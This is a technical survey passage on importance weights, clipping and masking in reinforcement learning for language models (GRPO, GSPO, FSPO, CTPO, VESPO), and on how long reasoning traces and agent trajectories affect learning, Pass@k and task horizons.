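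Mao and colleagues make a different case for whole-response weights, based on the outcome reward. Suppose two responses share a long prefix and then diverge, one to a right answer with advantage 0.5 and the other to a wrong one with advantage −0.5. The old policy chose each continuation half the time, but the current policy chooses the right one 80% of the time. The prefix has become more valuable, so the update should make it more likely. Whole-response weights do this because the weights after the split are 1.6 and 0.4, which makes the average weighted advantage on the prefix $(1.6\times0.5-0.4\times0.5)/2=0.3$. Per-token weights give the shared tokens the same weights in both responses, so the two advantages cancel and the average is zero.

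Zheng and colleagues argue against per-token weights because an importance weight needs many samples from the same distribution, and GRPO has only one token from each next-token distribution. This argument is not very convincing, because a batch averages over many prefixes, and one unbiased sample from each is enough to make the average accurate.

Per-token weights therefore avoid the compounding only by leaving it out of the objective, which keeps updates stable but biases them. The bias is worth accepting while the product of ratios stays near 1, but keeping the product there for longer responses requires smaller updates or fresher data.

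### GSPO and length-aware clipping

Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO), the method of Zheng and colleagues, gives all tokens of a response the same weight, the geometric mean of the per-token ratios:

$$s(y)=w(y)^{1/H}=\exp\left(\frac1H\sum_{h=1}^{H}\log\rho_h\right).$$

GSPO clips whole responses instead of tokens. Raising the product of the token ratios to the power $1/H$, where $H$ is the response length, keeps long products on the same scale as short ones, but it also removes nearly all of the correction. If every token becomes 0.1% more likely, GSPO gives the response a weight of 1.001 at any length.

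In Zheng and colleagues' experiments, GSPO's clipping limits were 0.0003 below 1 and 0.0004 above it, compared with 0.2 and 0.27 for GRPO. A weight this close to 1 barely changes the gradient, so GSPO mainly filters which responses contribute to it. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) similarly finds that clipping matters much more than the importance weights in GRPO, because clipping regularizes the update.

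Yao and colleagues also explain why training without importance weights can work on old data. The identity behind DPO implies that $r(y)-\tau\log(\pi(y)/\pi_t(y))$ is equal for all responses to a prompt when $\pi$ is the KL-regularized optimal policy. Here the current policy $\pi_t$ is the reference, and $\tau$ corresponds to DPO's $\beta$. One gradient step towards equality gives the REINFORCE update with the group's average reward as its baseline, whichever policy generated the responses. Repeated steps are not guaranteed to reach the best policy, and Yao and colleagues show that without some limit on the updates, a poor mix of training responses can lead to a suboptimal policy.

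GSPO has nonetheless worked well in practice. Zheng and colleagues trained a model fine-tuned from Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, a mixture-of-experts model, splitting each batch into four mini-batches. GSPO reached higher training rewards and benchmark scores than GRPO with the same amount of compute, even though it clipped about 100 times as many tokens. They also used it to train the released Qwen3 models. In autumn 2026, *ACLArena* (2026) and *Glasseek* (2026) still used it to train agents.

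GSPO's limits treat short and long responses differently. The log weight has a spread of about $0.03\sqrt H$, but GSPO's limit on it is proportional to $H$, so long responses rarely exceed it. A fixed limit on the full weight has the opposite effect. Mao and colleagues propose FSPO, which limits the log weight to about $0.03\sqrt H$ in either direction. Under their normal approximation, the share of responses outside each limit is:

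| Limit on the size of the log weight | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 0.51 (a weight of 1.67) | 59% | 87% |
| $0.0004H$, as in GSPO | 68% | 19% |
| $0.03\sqrt H$, as in FSPO | 32% | 32% |

Actual clipping rates are lower because the upper limit applies mainly to good responses and the lower limit to bad ones, but the pattern still affects learning. Under the fixed limit, Mao and colleagues saw response lengths grow out of control, and much of the extra text was filler. They suggest the limit had suppressed the penalty on long wrong answers.

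On Qwen3-8B-Base, with responses of up to 18,000 tokens, FSPO's best checkpoint averaged 49.8% on three mathematics benchmarks, compared with 47.8% for the fixed limit, 47.7% for GRPO and 47.0% for GSPO. On a 1.7-billion-parameter model, the fixed limit was slightly ahead. Gains of two or three points from a single random seed are modest evidence for FSPO. It also only partly solves the original problem, because the largest weight it allows still grows with response length, from 2.6 at 1,000 tokens to 20 at 10,000. That growth is slower than exponential, but the limit biases the gradient for every response that reaches it.

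### Weights for prefixes

For a token at position $h$, the factors after $h$ may be unnecessary. If the advantage of a token depends only on the text up to that token, the correct weight is the cumulative product

$$\rho_{1:h}=\prod_{j=1}^{h}\rho_j.$$

The ratios for later tokens average 1 whatever came before them, so including them adds variance without removing any bias. Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization* and use it as the basis for a method called CTPO. In the example with ratios of 1.5 and 0.5, leaving out the later ratios reduces the second moment at the 25th of 50 tokens from 70,000 to about 265. The last token has no later ratios to leave out, so its variance still grows exponentially with length.

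The proof also requires a separate advantage for each token, while CTPO, like GRPO, uses one outcome score for all tokens in a response. That score depends on how the old policy finished the response. CTPO therefore corrects for how often the current policy reaches a prefix, but not for how the current policy would continue from it. In Mao and colleagues' example, the shared prefix has the same cumulative weight in both responses, so the push on it is again zero.

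CTPO also needs clipping. Zhang and colleagues scale the limits on the log weight with $\sqrt h$, for the same reason that FSPO uses $\sqrt H$. They trained models to solve competition problems by writing and running Python code, with up to five turns and 8,000 tokens.

| Average accuracy on four competitions | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 43.2% | 54.6% |
| GSPO | 47.7% | 55.5% |
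| CTPO | 51.4% | 58.8% |

With a fixed clipping range, CTPO scored 55.7% on the larger model, almost the same as GSPO. Most of its advantage on that model seems to depend on the position-dependent clipping limits rather than on the cumulative weights alone.

*HISPO* (2026) also applies importance weights to units between a single token and the full response. It uses entropy to divide a response into segments and gives each segment its own weight, so a long chain of reasoning doesn't share one weight as it does in GSPO.

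### Reshaping the whole-response weight

Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *VESPO*, keep the full product $w$ without dividing its logarithm by length, but pass it through a function that limits its influence:

$$\phi(w)=w^{c_1}e^{c_2(1-w)}.$$

They derive this form by looking for a distribution that stays near the old policy, leans towards the new one and keeps the average weight below a set limit. In practice they use $c_1=2$ and $c_2=3$ for responses with a positive advantage, and $c_1=3$ and $c_2=2$ for the rest.

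When the advantage is positive, reshaping leaves a true weight of 1 unchanged and changes 0.1 to 0.15, 2 to 0.2, and 10 to practically zero. The reshaped weight never exceeds 1.25, so its second moment stays below 1.6 no matter how long the response is or how old the policy that generated it is.

VESPO gets this bound by giving up the original correction. If the new policy produces a response ten times as often as the old one, true importance weighting counts it ten times as much, whereas VESPO almost ignores it. VESPO learns mainly from responses whose probability has changed little, and fewer responses qualify as length increases because the log weights spread out. It therefore avoids the exponential variance, but it introduces bias and loses usable data.

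Its experiments cover the widest range of staleness. Shen and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base on mathematics for 1,500 updates, with a maximum length of 16,384 tokens, and split each batch into 4 to 64 mini-batches. The comparison includes SAPO, which reduces extreme per-token ratios smoothly instead of clipping them. The table gives average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks.

| Mini-batches per batch | GRPO | GSPO | SAPO | VESPO |
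|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 54.0% | 59.9% | 65.2% | 70.0% |
| 8 | 57.0% | 59.1% | 51.7% | 70.0% |
| 16 | 51.1% | 58.3% | 50.5% | 67.3% |
| 32 | 52.4% | 50.0% | 20.9% | 64.5% |
| 64 | 48.6% | 47.6% | 16.5% | 61.8% |

VESPO lost about eight points as staleness rose sixteenfold, but it beat the other methods at every level. Those methods ran with their published settings, which their developers had not chosen for such old data. VESPO's advantage was much smaller on models without mixture-of-experts layers. With eight mini-batches, VESPO and SAPO tied at 60.9% on Qwen3-8B-Base, and VESPO led by 1.5 points on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model.

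Shen and colleagues also tested VESPO with length normalization, dividing the log weight by $H$, and training collapsed after about 350 updates. They attribute the collapse to a bias that favors long responses. The division also brings nearly every weight close to 1, where $\phi$ leaves nearly every response at full strength, and this may be a simpler explanation. The modified VESPO then has no working filter, whereas GSPO can still filter weights this close to 1 with its very narrow clipping limits.

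### Masking whole responses

Li and colleagues leave the per-token objective in place and discard responses on which the two policies differ too much. Their method, Trust Region Masking, works as follows:

1. During generation, save the sampling policy's next-token distribution at every position.
2. During training, compute the KL divergence between that distribution and the current policy's, again at every position.
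3. If the largest divergence in a response exceeds a threshold, give the whole response zero weight in the update.

A variant tests the average divergence instead of the largest.

The method addresses a case that PPO's clipping does not cover. Clipping stops an update from raising the probability of a good token too far, but it does not limit the penalty on a bad token whose ratio is already too high. If an expert switch produces a ratio of 900 in a wrong answer, that token's gradient is multiplied by 900. Masking only that token would prevent this, but Li and colleagues argue that it would not restore any guarantee, because the two policies would still differ after that prefix.

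The same is true of masking the whole response. The error bounds require the divergence to be below the threshold after every prefix that the policies can reach, and discarding a sampled response does not change either policy. Li and colleagues acknowledge this and treat an acceptance rate above 70% as evidence that the condition probably holds. The thresholds in their experiments are also far too loose for the bounds to be informative. One is 0.05, which is over 10,000 times the value at which the $H^{3/2}$ bound falls below 1 for 4,096 tokens. Li and colleagues claimed the first non-vacuous guarantees in an early version of the paper, but in the conference version they say only that the method "reduces the vacuity of traditional bounds".

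The experiments provide better support than the bounds. Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base on mathematics, using vLLM to generate responses and different software to train. Each generated batch was the same size as the training batch, so software differences were the main source of mismatch. With PPO clipping, the difference between the two programs' probabilities grew sharply and the score on the AIME 2025 competition fell. Per-token weights worked better without clipping. Masking kept training stable with a threshold of 0.05 on the largest divergence or 0.001 on the average. When the thresholds were doubled, training collapsed with either test alone but not with both together.

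Masking can also remove long responses more often than short ones. If each token has a one in 10,000 chance of exceeding the threshold, 90% of 1,000-token responses are kept, but only 37% of 10,000-token responses are. Li and colleagues propose a version of masking that adjusts for length.

Training libraries already offer related filters. *When Speed Kills Stability* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that the VeRL library added masking by the geometric mean of the ratios in October 2025. The documentation of another library, Swift, describes a mask, off by default, that removes a response only if it is too far from the sampling policy and has a negative advantage.

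### Reducing the mismatch at its source

Developers can also make the two policies agree more closely, which lowers both variance and bias. For mixture-of-experts models, Zheng and colleagues earlier used Routing Replay, which records the experts that the old policy chose and makes the updated policy use them when computing the ratios. Their model needed this to converge under GRPO but not under GSPO. *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers* (2025) records the routes in the inference software and replays them in training, so that training and inference at least use the same experts.

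Replay takes memory and communication, and the saved routes become outdated as training changes the router. *PR2* (2026) addresses this by predicting how the router will change and using that prediction to choose experts during generation. In Shen and colleagues' tests, VESPO without replay matched GRPO with replay, and VESPO with replay did best, so the two kinds of remedy seem to complement each other.

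Making the inference and training software agree exactly would remove the numerical differences, but not the staleness caused by repeated updates or asynchronous generation, as *Router Drift Control* (2026) points out. *Beyond Precision* (2026) finds that the size of the numerical differences depends on the parameter values the model has reached in training, and that smaller updates suppress the differences. *The Mirage of Optimizing Training Policies* (Liang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) argues for changing the objective so that each update improves the policy as the inference software runs it.

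## Long reasoning traces and agent trajectories in practice

An importance weight depends on the probability of one response. Whether a model can solve a problem depends on the total probability of all the responses that reach a correct answer, which can be far larger than the probability of any one of them.

### The total probability of success

A reasoning trace is the text that a model writes on the way to its answer. The success probability of a policy $\pi$ on a problem $x$ is a sum over every trace that ends correctly:

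$$p_\pi(x)=\sum_{y\ \text{correct}}\pi(y\mid x).$$

Suppose each of a model's traces contains 200 choices between two equally likely wordings, and none of these choices affects the answer. No single trace has a probability above $2^{-200}$, but the model may still solve the problem half the time, in which case finding a solution takes two draws on average. The unknown-string problem is hard because only one response is correct.

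Training can change the density ratio of a trace enormously without changing the chance of success. If the trained model always picks the first wording at 50 of those choices, a trace with all 50 becomes $2^{50}$, or about $10^{15}$, times as likely, and the model solves no more problems than before. In general,

$$\frac{p_\pi(x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x)}=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\!\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\;\middle|\;y\text{ correct}\right].$$

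This average merges traces the way a state ratio merges histories. It can't exceed $1/p_{\text{ref}}$, so if the base model solves a problem once in 100 attempts, the average is at most 100 regardless of trace length.

A long trace can also contain several attempts. *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026) models how reasoning can use earlier failed attempts. It assumes that after any correct prefix, the base model takes a correct next step with at least some minimum probability. A model that could always spot its first wrong step and retry from there would save as much within a single trace as a learner that returns to stored prefixes.

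Such traces have to be long, but models may rarely write long ones. Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026) prove in *Think Longer to Explore Deeper* that if a model stops with probability at least $\epsilon$ at every token, its chance of reaching $L$ tokens is at most $(1-\epsilon)^{L-1}$. For $\epsilon=0.001$ and 10,000 tokens, this bound is 0.0045%. The bound is weak for a model that almost never stops mid-argument, because $\epsilon$ is then tiny. Their training method penalizes both repetition and wrong answers that are too short. It raised average scores by 4.4% on tasks like those in training and by 2.7% on others.

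### Repeated sampling before and after reinforcement learning

Pass@k, with $k$ attempts at each problem, depends only on the problems' success probabilities:

$$\text{Pass@}k=\mathbb{E}_x\big[1-(1-p_\pi(x))^k\big].$$

At large $k$, Pass@$k$ depends mainly on the problems that a model rarely solves. Suppose a base model solves one problem 50% of the time and another 1% of the time, while a trained model solves the first 95% of the time and never solves the second. Training raises average Pass@1 from 25.5% to 47.5% but lowers average Pass@256 from 96% to 50%.

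Yue and colleagues (2025) reported that reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers often raised Pass@1 but left Pass@k at large $k$ near or below the base model's level, as Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) recount in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*.

The KL-regularized objective does not call for this loss. Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, points out that its exact optimum raises every success probability above zero. In the notation used here, $p$ becomes

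$$\frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{1-p+p\,e^{1/\beta}},$$

which for $p=0.01$ and $\beta=0.1$ is 99.6%. But a training step sees only a few responses. With $p=0.01$ and eight responses per prompt, all eight are wrong 92% of the time. GRPO then gives each of them an advantage of zero and learns nothing from the prompt. Meanwhile, updates from easier prompts change the shared parameters and may remove the rare correct traces before training has reinforced them.

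Zhou tested this explanation on Qwen2.5-7B by sampling eight responses per prompt from the base model. For prompts where none was correct, Zhou replaced the GRPO update with a penalty for moving away from the base model. Across three random seeds, this improved both Pass@1 and Pass@256 over ordinary GRPO. The model trained with ordinary GRPO no longer solved problems that the base model had rarely solved, as the explanation predicts.

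Cai and colleagues compared ordinary reinforcement learning with a teacher-assisted version. In each of the assisted version's three rounds, they drew 256 samples per problem to find problems at the edge of the model's ability, fine-tuned the model on the teacher's worked solutions to 20 of them, and then ran GRPO. On three mathematics benchmarks and five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, ordinary training lowered Pass@256 by 0.5 points on average, while the assisted version raised it by 9.8 points over the base model. The teacher's solutions added information that the model's own samples lacked, so this result doesn't show that reinforcement learning alone can produce the same gain.

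Agents may differ from models that answer in a single response. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on 200 questions that require a search tool, then counted the test problems each model solved at least once in 64 attempts.

| Problems solved, out of 100 | Base model | After GRPO | Gained | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
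| Mathematics, no search tool | 84 | 84 | 3 | 3 |
| Two independent searches | 82 | 86 | 5 | 1 |
| Second search depends on the first | 77 | 81 | 5 | 1 |

Zhai and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning creates new abilities on tasks whose searches build on each other, but the evidence is weak. Those tasks showed five gains and one loss, the same split as tasks with independent searches. If each changed problem were equally likely to be a gain or a loss, a split at least this uneven would happen 22% of the time. Combining the two kinds of search task gives ten gains and two losses, and a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about 4% of the time. The mathematics row provides little evidence about training on mathematics, because the training set contained none. Imitating expert searches on the same 200 questions reduced the figure in the last row to 73.

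Zhu, Jin and colleagues (November 2026) found larger gains in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*. In four environments, including coding and database queries, their trained agents continued to outperform the base model as the number of attempts grew. With eight attempts, GRPO raised Qwen3-4B's success rate from 48.3% to 59.0% on the coding task and from 33.5% to 46.0% on the database task.

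Part of the dispute comes from the idea of a fixed boundary between problems a model can and cannot solve. A softmax model gives every token some probability, so with unlimited attempts it would eventually solve any problem that has a correct response. The experiments measure whether success probabilities cross a threshold set by the number of attempts. A problem that a model fails 256 times in a row may still have a success probability of about 1%. On this reading, the 2026 results conflict less than they seem to. Ordinary training does little for a problem unless it samples correct responses often enough to reinforce them.

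In *S3AC*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) trained a 35-billion-parameter model on problems with checkable answers. Among responses longer than 24,000 tokens, 5.0% were correct at first and 61.8% were correct after 1,600 gradient steps. Early samples therefore contain few long, correct responses to learn from. The success rate rose by a factor of about 12, but calculating a density ratio for long, correct responses would also require the share of all responses that are long, before and after training. The original model may have solved many of the same problems in fewer tokens, so the low initial rate doesn't mean it couldn't solve them.

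Shen and colleagues used the comparison to choose training data for a critic, a model that predicts the final score from a partial response. A critic trained on responses from policies of different strengths led to an average benchmark score of 80.78, compared with 79.86 for one trained only on the initial policy's responses. The first critic was also trained on five times as many responses, so the 0.9-point difference may not be due entirely to their variety.

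### Only the agent's choices compound

An agent alternates between reading an observation $o_t$, such as a command's output, and writing a response $a_t$, such as the next command. Let $h_t$ be everything up to and including $o_t$. The probability of a trajectory $\tau$ with $H$ turns is

$$\pi(\tau)=\prod_{t=1}^{H}P(o_t\mid h_{t-1},a_{t-1})\,\pi(a_t\mid h_t).$$

The environment's probabilities $P$ are the same whichever policy is acting, so they cancel in the density ratio:

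$$\frac{\pi(\tau)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\tau)}=\prod_{t=1}^{H}\frac{\pi(a_t\mid h_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t\mid h_t)}.$$

A 50,000-token log file printed by a command adds nothing to the density ratio, but it can still make the task harder because it affects what the agent does next.

The terms cancel only if both policies act in the same environment. If an agent trains in a simulator and then works with real customers, the density ratio between its training trajectories and its real ones has an extra factor for every observation. These factors also compound, and they are hard to estimate. The survey *Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support* lists as an open question what a learner can determine about the ratio for a single turn without knowing how users behave.

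Zhu and colleagues computed the remaining product for an agent on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. Over successful trajectories of the trained agent, the log ratio to the base model grew to about 228, which corresponds to a density ratio of $10^{99}$. The individual actions still looked fairly ordinary to the base model. Their average negative log probability was 12.2, compared with 10.3 for the base model's own actions. (The log ratio also counts the reasoning before each action, which these averages leave out.)

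Despite the ratio of $10^{99}$, the base model needs far fewer attempts than that to succeed, because many other trajectories also succeed. The log ratio of 228 may also not be exact. Zhu and colleagues report an average log ratio of 26 for the base model's own successful trajectories. Since the density ratio averages 1 over everything the base model generates, an exact average of 26 would mean that the base model succeeds less than once in $10^{11}$ attempts, and it clearly succeeds more often than that. One possible cause of the discrepancy is that the agents sampled at a setting that favors likely tokens, while the log ratio used the unadjusted probabilities.

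### When a whole turn is the action

Many methods treat a whole turn as a single action. This doesn't change the trajectory's density ratio, because a turn's ratio is the product of its tokens' ratios. With 20 turns of 50 tokens and a ratio of 1.1 at every token, the product has 20 factors of about 117 instead of 1,000 factors of 1.1. A learner that samples turn by turn from saved states might need about 117 draws per turn, or 2,300 in all, while the ratio for sampling whole trajectories would be about $10^{41}$. The estimate of 2,300 may be too high, because many wordings lead to the same command, and what matters is the base model's chance of writing any turn with the right effect.

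Random observations also remove a limit on the density ratio. For a single response, KL regularization caps the ratio at $e^{R_{\max}/\beta}$, because the values of successive prefixes cancel. For an agent, the value $Q_t$ of an action is an average over the observations that might follow, and the next value $V_{t+1}$ depends on the one that actually does. The sum becomes

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^*_\beta(\tau)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\tau)}=r(\tau)-V_1+\sum_{t=1}^{H-1}(Q_t-V_{t+1}).$$

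Each term in the last sum measures bad luck, so a trajectory's density ratio can exceed the cap when the agent repeatedly makes good choices but is unlucky. Suppose a command works half the time, and the agent earns a reward of 1 if it works. The agent may try it up to three times. At each turn, the base model tries the command with probability 1% and otherwise gives up. With $\beta=0.1$, the cap for a single response would be about 22,000, but a trajectory with three attempts has a density ratio of about 308,000.

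*SeeUPO*, by Hu, Fu and colleagues (2026), treats each turn as the action of a separate agent and updates the turns from last to first, so each one adapts to the improved turns after it. On two benchmarks of tool use, Qwen3-14B trained this way averaged 60.8% over four attempts, a relative improvement of 43% to 55% over standard algorithms. Updating from last to first also worked best of the orders Hu and colleagues tried. Their theorem guarantees convergence to the best policy but doesn't bound the number of samples needed, so poor coverage could still make learning very slow.

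Many of an agent's turns hardly affect the result. *Drowning in Routine* (Pernot and Retault, 2026) defines decision density as the fraction of turns at which the choice of action affects the final score. At the other turns, all actions are equally good, so the KL-regularized optimal policy matches the reference policy and the ratio can stay at 1. These turns still add noise when every turn receives the same final score. If the decision density is $\rho$, a method with an accurate score for each turn has a signal-to-noise ratio about $1/\sqrt\rho$ times that of one using the same final score for every turn. For an agent with 10 important turns out of 200, that is a factor of about 4.5, much milder than exponential growth. The formula explained 99.9% of the variation in an artificial environment where Pernot and Retault could set $\rho$ exactly, but real agents' turns don't divide cleanly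 into important and routine ones.

### Where an agent can go back

Reset access for an agent requires restoring the environment as well as the text. A developer can copy a code sandbox, including its files and running programs, and restart from the copy many times. A proof checker can return to any earlier proof state. If an environment cannot save its state but responds deterministically, the agent can return to a state by starting over and repeating its earlier actions. If the responses are random, the same actions may lead to a different state.

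Some agent tasks can't be reset, because nobody can take back a sent email or a completed payment, and a live user remembers the first attempt. Developers can train for these tasks in a simulator that allows resets, but then any difference between the simulator's responses and real ones becomes part of the density ratio.

Zhu and colleagues used restored states to find what training had improved. They put Qwen3-4B and its GRPO-trained version in identical situations and sampled 16 actions from each. The trained model chose better in only 46.8% of situations in the coding task and 42.8% in FrozenLake, a grid-navigation game. They then inserted a wrong action and let both models continue from the resulting state.

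| From identical states after an error | Base model | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake, task completed | 38.6% | 51.3% |
| Coding, task completed | 22.9% | 38.5% |

The trained model also chose the better next action in about two thirds of these states. This is direct evidence that it got better at recovering from errors but not at making ordinary decisions.

An agent that relies on recovering from its mistakes needs enough turns to do so, and the mistakes must be reversible. On the coding task, GRPO raised the eight-attempt success rate of the larger Qwen3-8B from 56.8% to 66.5% with the full ten turns, but lowered it from 42.8% to 31.5% with a quarter of the turns. Varying the turn limit during training removed this weakness, and the success rate was 45.5% with the short limit and 66.8% with the full one. Zhu and colleagues warn that the same weakness could be dangerous in financial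 or database work, where a single wrong action may be permanent.

### Experiments that vary length

*Milestone-Guided Policy Learning for Long-Horizon Language Agents* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tests intermediate rewards on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks. Its method, BEACON, detects milestones such as picking up or heating an object. It rewards the actions that lead to each milestone, giving later actions more credit, and compares them only with actions from trajectories that reached the same milestone. The baselines include GRPO, which rewards only the final result, and GiGPO, which compares actions taken from the same state in different trajectories. The table groups tasks by the number of actions in the shortest solution.

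| Success rate | Up to 4 actions | 5 to 7 | 8 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, 1.5 billion parameters | 76.7% | 73.9% | 53.5% |
| GiGPO, 1.5 billion | 90.7% | 84.3% | 79.5% |
| BEACON, 1.5 billion | 96.8% | 87.0% | 92.9% |
| GRPO, 7 billion | 84.1% | 79.7% | 64.7% |
| BEACON, 7 billion | 95.1% | 94.9% | 90.0% |

On the smaller model, BEACON's relative gain over GRPO was 26.2% for short tasks, 17.7% for medium ones and 73.6% for long ones. On the larger model, the gains were 13%, 19% and 39%. Between 39% and 47% of the trajectories sampled in GRPO training reached a milestone but failed the task, and GRPO scored them the same as complete failures. BEACON raised the share of trajectories that provided a useful signal from 23.7% to 82.0%.

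The comparison supports using intermediate rewards, but it is a weak test of exponential growth because eight actions is not many and the longer tasks may also be harder in other ways.

Fu, Frans and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching*, isolated the effect of length more cleanly by adding subproblems of the same kind. In one task the model solves a series of independent arithmetic puzzles, and in another it applies a chain of matrix operations, each depending on the one before. The outcome reward requires every part to be correct. Progressive point matching instead takes a list of intermediate results from one reference solution and rewards each segment of a response for the new results it reaches. A response that reaches the final answer gets credit for all the intermediate results, so a model can get there by a different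 route without losing reward.

If each of $n$ subproblems succeeds with probability $p$, the signal-to-noise ratio of the outcome reward is proportional to $p^{n/2}$. The number of trajectories needed to average out the noise grows roughly as $p^{-n}$, which for $p=0.8$ is about 9 at 10 subproblems and 7,500 at 40. In the experiments, GRPO with the outcome reward needed exponentially more trajectories as problems became longer, and the advantage of progressive point matching grew with length. Progressive point matching also improved the model on mathematics problems with almost no initial successes, where training with the outcome reward produced no improvement.

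Fu and colleagues prove that their reward has the same optimal policies as the outcome reward, provided that some policy can always reach the answer. On very hard problems, there may be no such policy. If there are ten points to reach, each worth 1, a policy that always reaches nine but never finishes earns 9, which is more than the average of 5 earned by a policy that finishes half the time and otherwise reaches none.

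In imitation learning, training on more of a long trajectory is not always better. Dang, Just and Jia (2026), in *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training*, trained several versions of Qwen3-8B on a stronger model's command-line sessions, with the sessions cut off at a different length for each version. They gave each version eight attempts at every task in Terminal-Bench.

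| Tokens kept from each session | 4K | 8K | 12K | 16K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved at least once | 24 | 25 | 29 | 26 |
| Successful attempts | 78 | 97 | 111 | 110 |
| Successes after recovering from an error | 61 | 72 | 82 | 83 |
| Training time in hours | 10 | 22 | 35 | 51 |

Most of the additional successes came from attempts that recovered from an error. The benefit ended beyond 12,000 tokens, and successful attempts became longer.

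Dang and colleagues then trained on short beginnings first and added only the continuations to which the resulting model assigned the highest probability. At 16,000 tokens, successful attempts rose from 110 to 126. Training with half of the long data produced 122 successes and took 23% less time. The selection favors continuations that the model already covers fairly well, so the result fits the view that coverage limits learning, although they didn't measure density ratios.

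### Tasks that take people a week

Current models complete far longer tasks than those in these experiments. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, defines a model's 50% horizon as the time human experts take on a task that the model is likely to complete half the time. METR updated its measurements on November 20, 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks that models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

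The horizon cannot be converted into a density ratio because it measures human working time, not tokens or decisions. It does limit how often the agent can make fatal errors. If a week-long task takes 10,000 actions and each can independently ruin it, succeeding half the time requires a fatal error rate of about one in 14,000 actions. An agent that can recover from errors can make them more often. If each of 1,000 steps has an independent 1% chance of error, an agent that never recovers finishes 0.004% of tasks, while one that repairs 99% of its errors finishes 90%.

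Recovery is the explanation with the most direct support, which comes from comparing identical error states. Intermediate checks also have experimental support, since BEACON and progressive point matching both changed the reward and produced larger gains on longer tasks. The idea that only a few decisions are uncertain fits the measurements of pivotal tokens in single responses, but for agents the main test is Pernot and Retault's artificial environment. All of these tests used short tasks, and those on language models used models with at most 8 billion parameters, so applying the results to week-long work is an extrapolation.

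Success on long tasks also depends on whether someone can check the work. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff judged none of the AI-designed evaluations in the update useful. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research organization Epoch AI, and none met its standard for employees.
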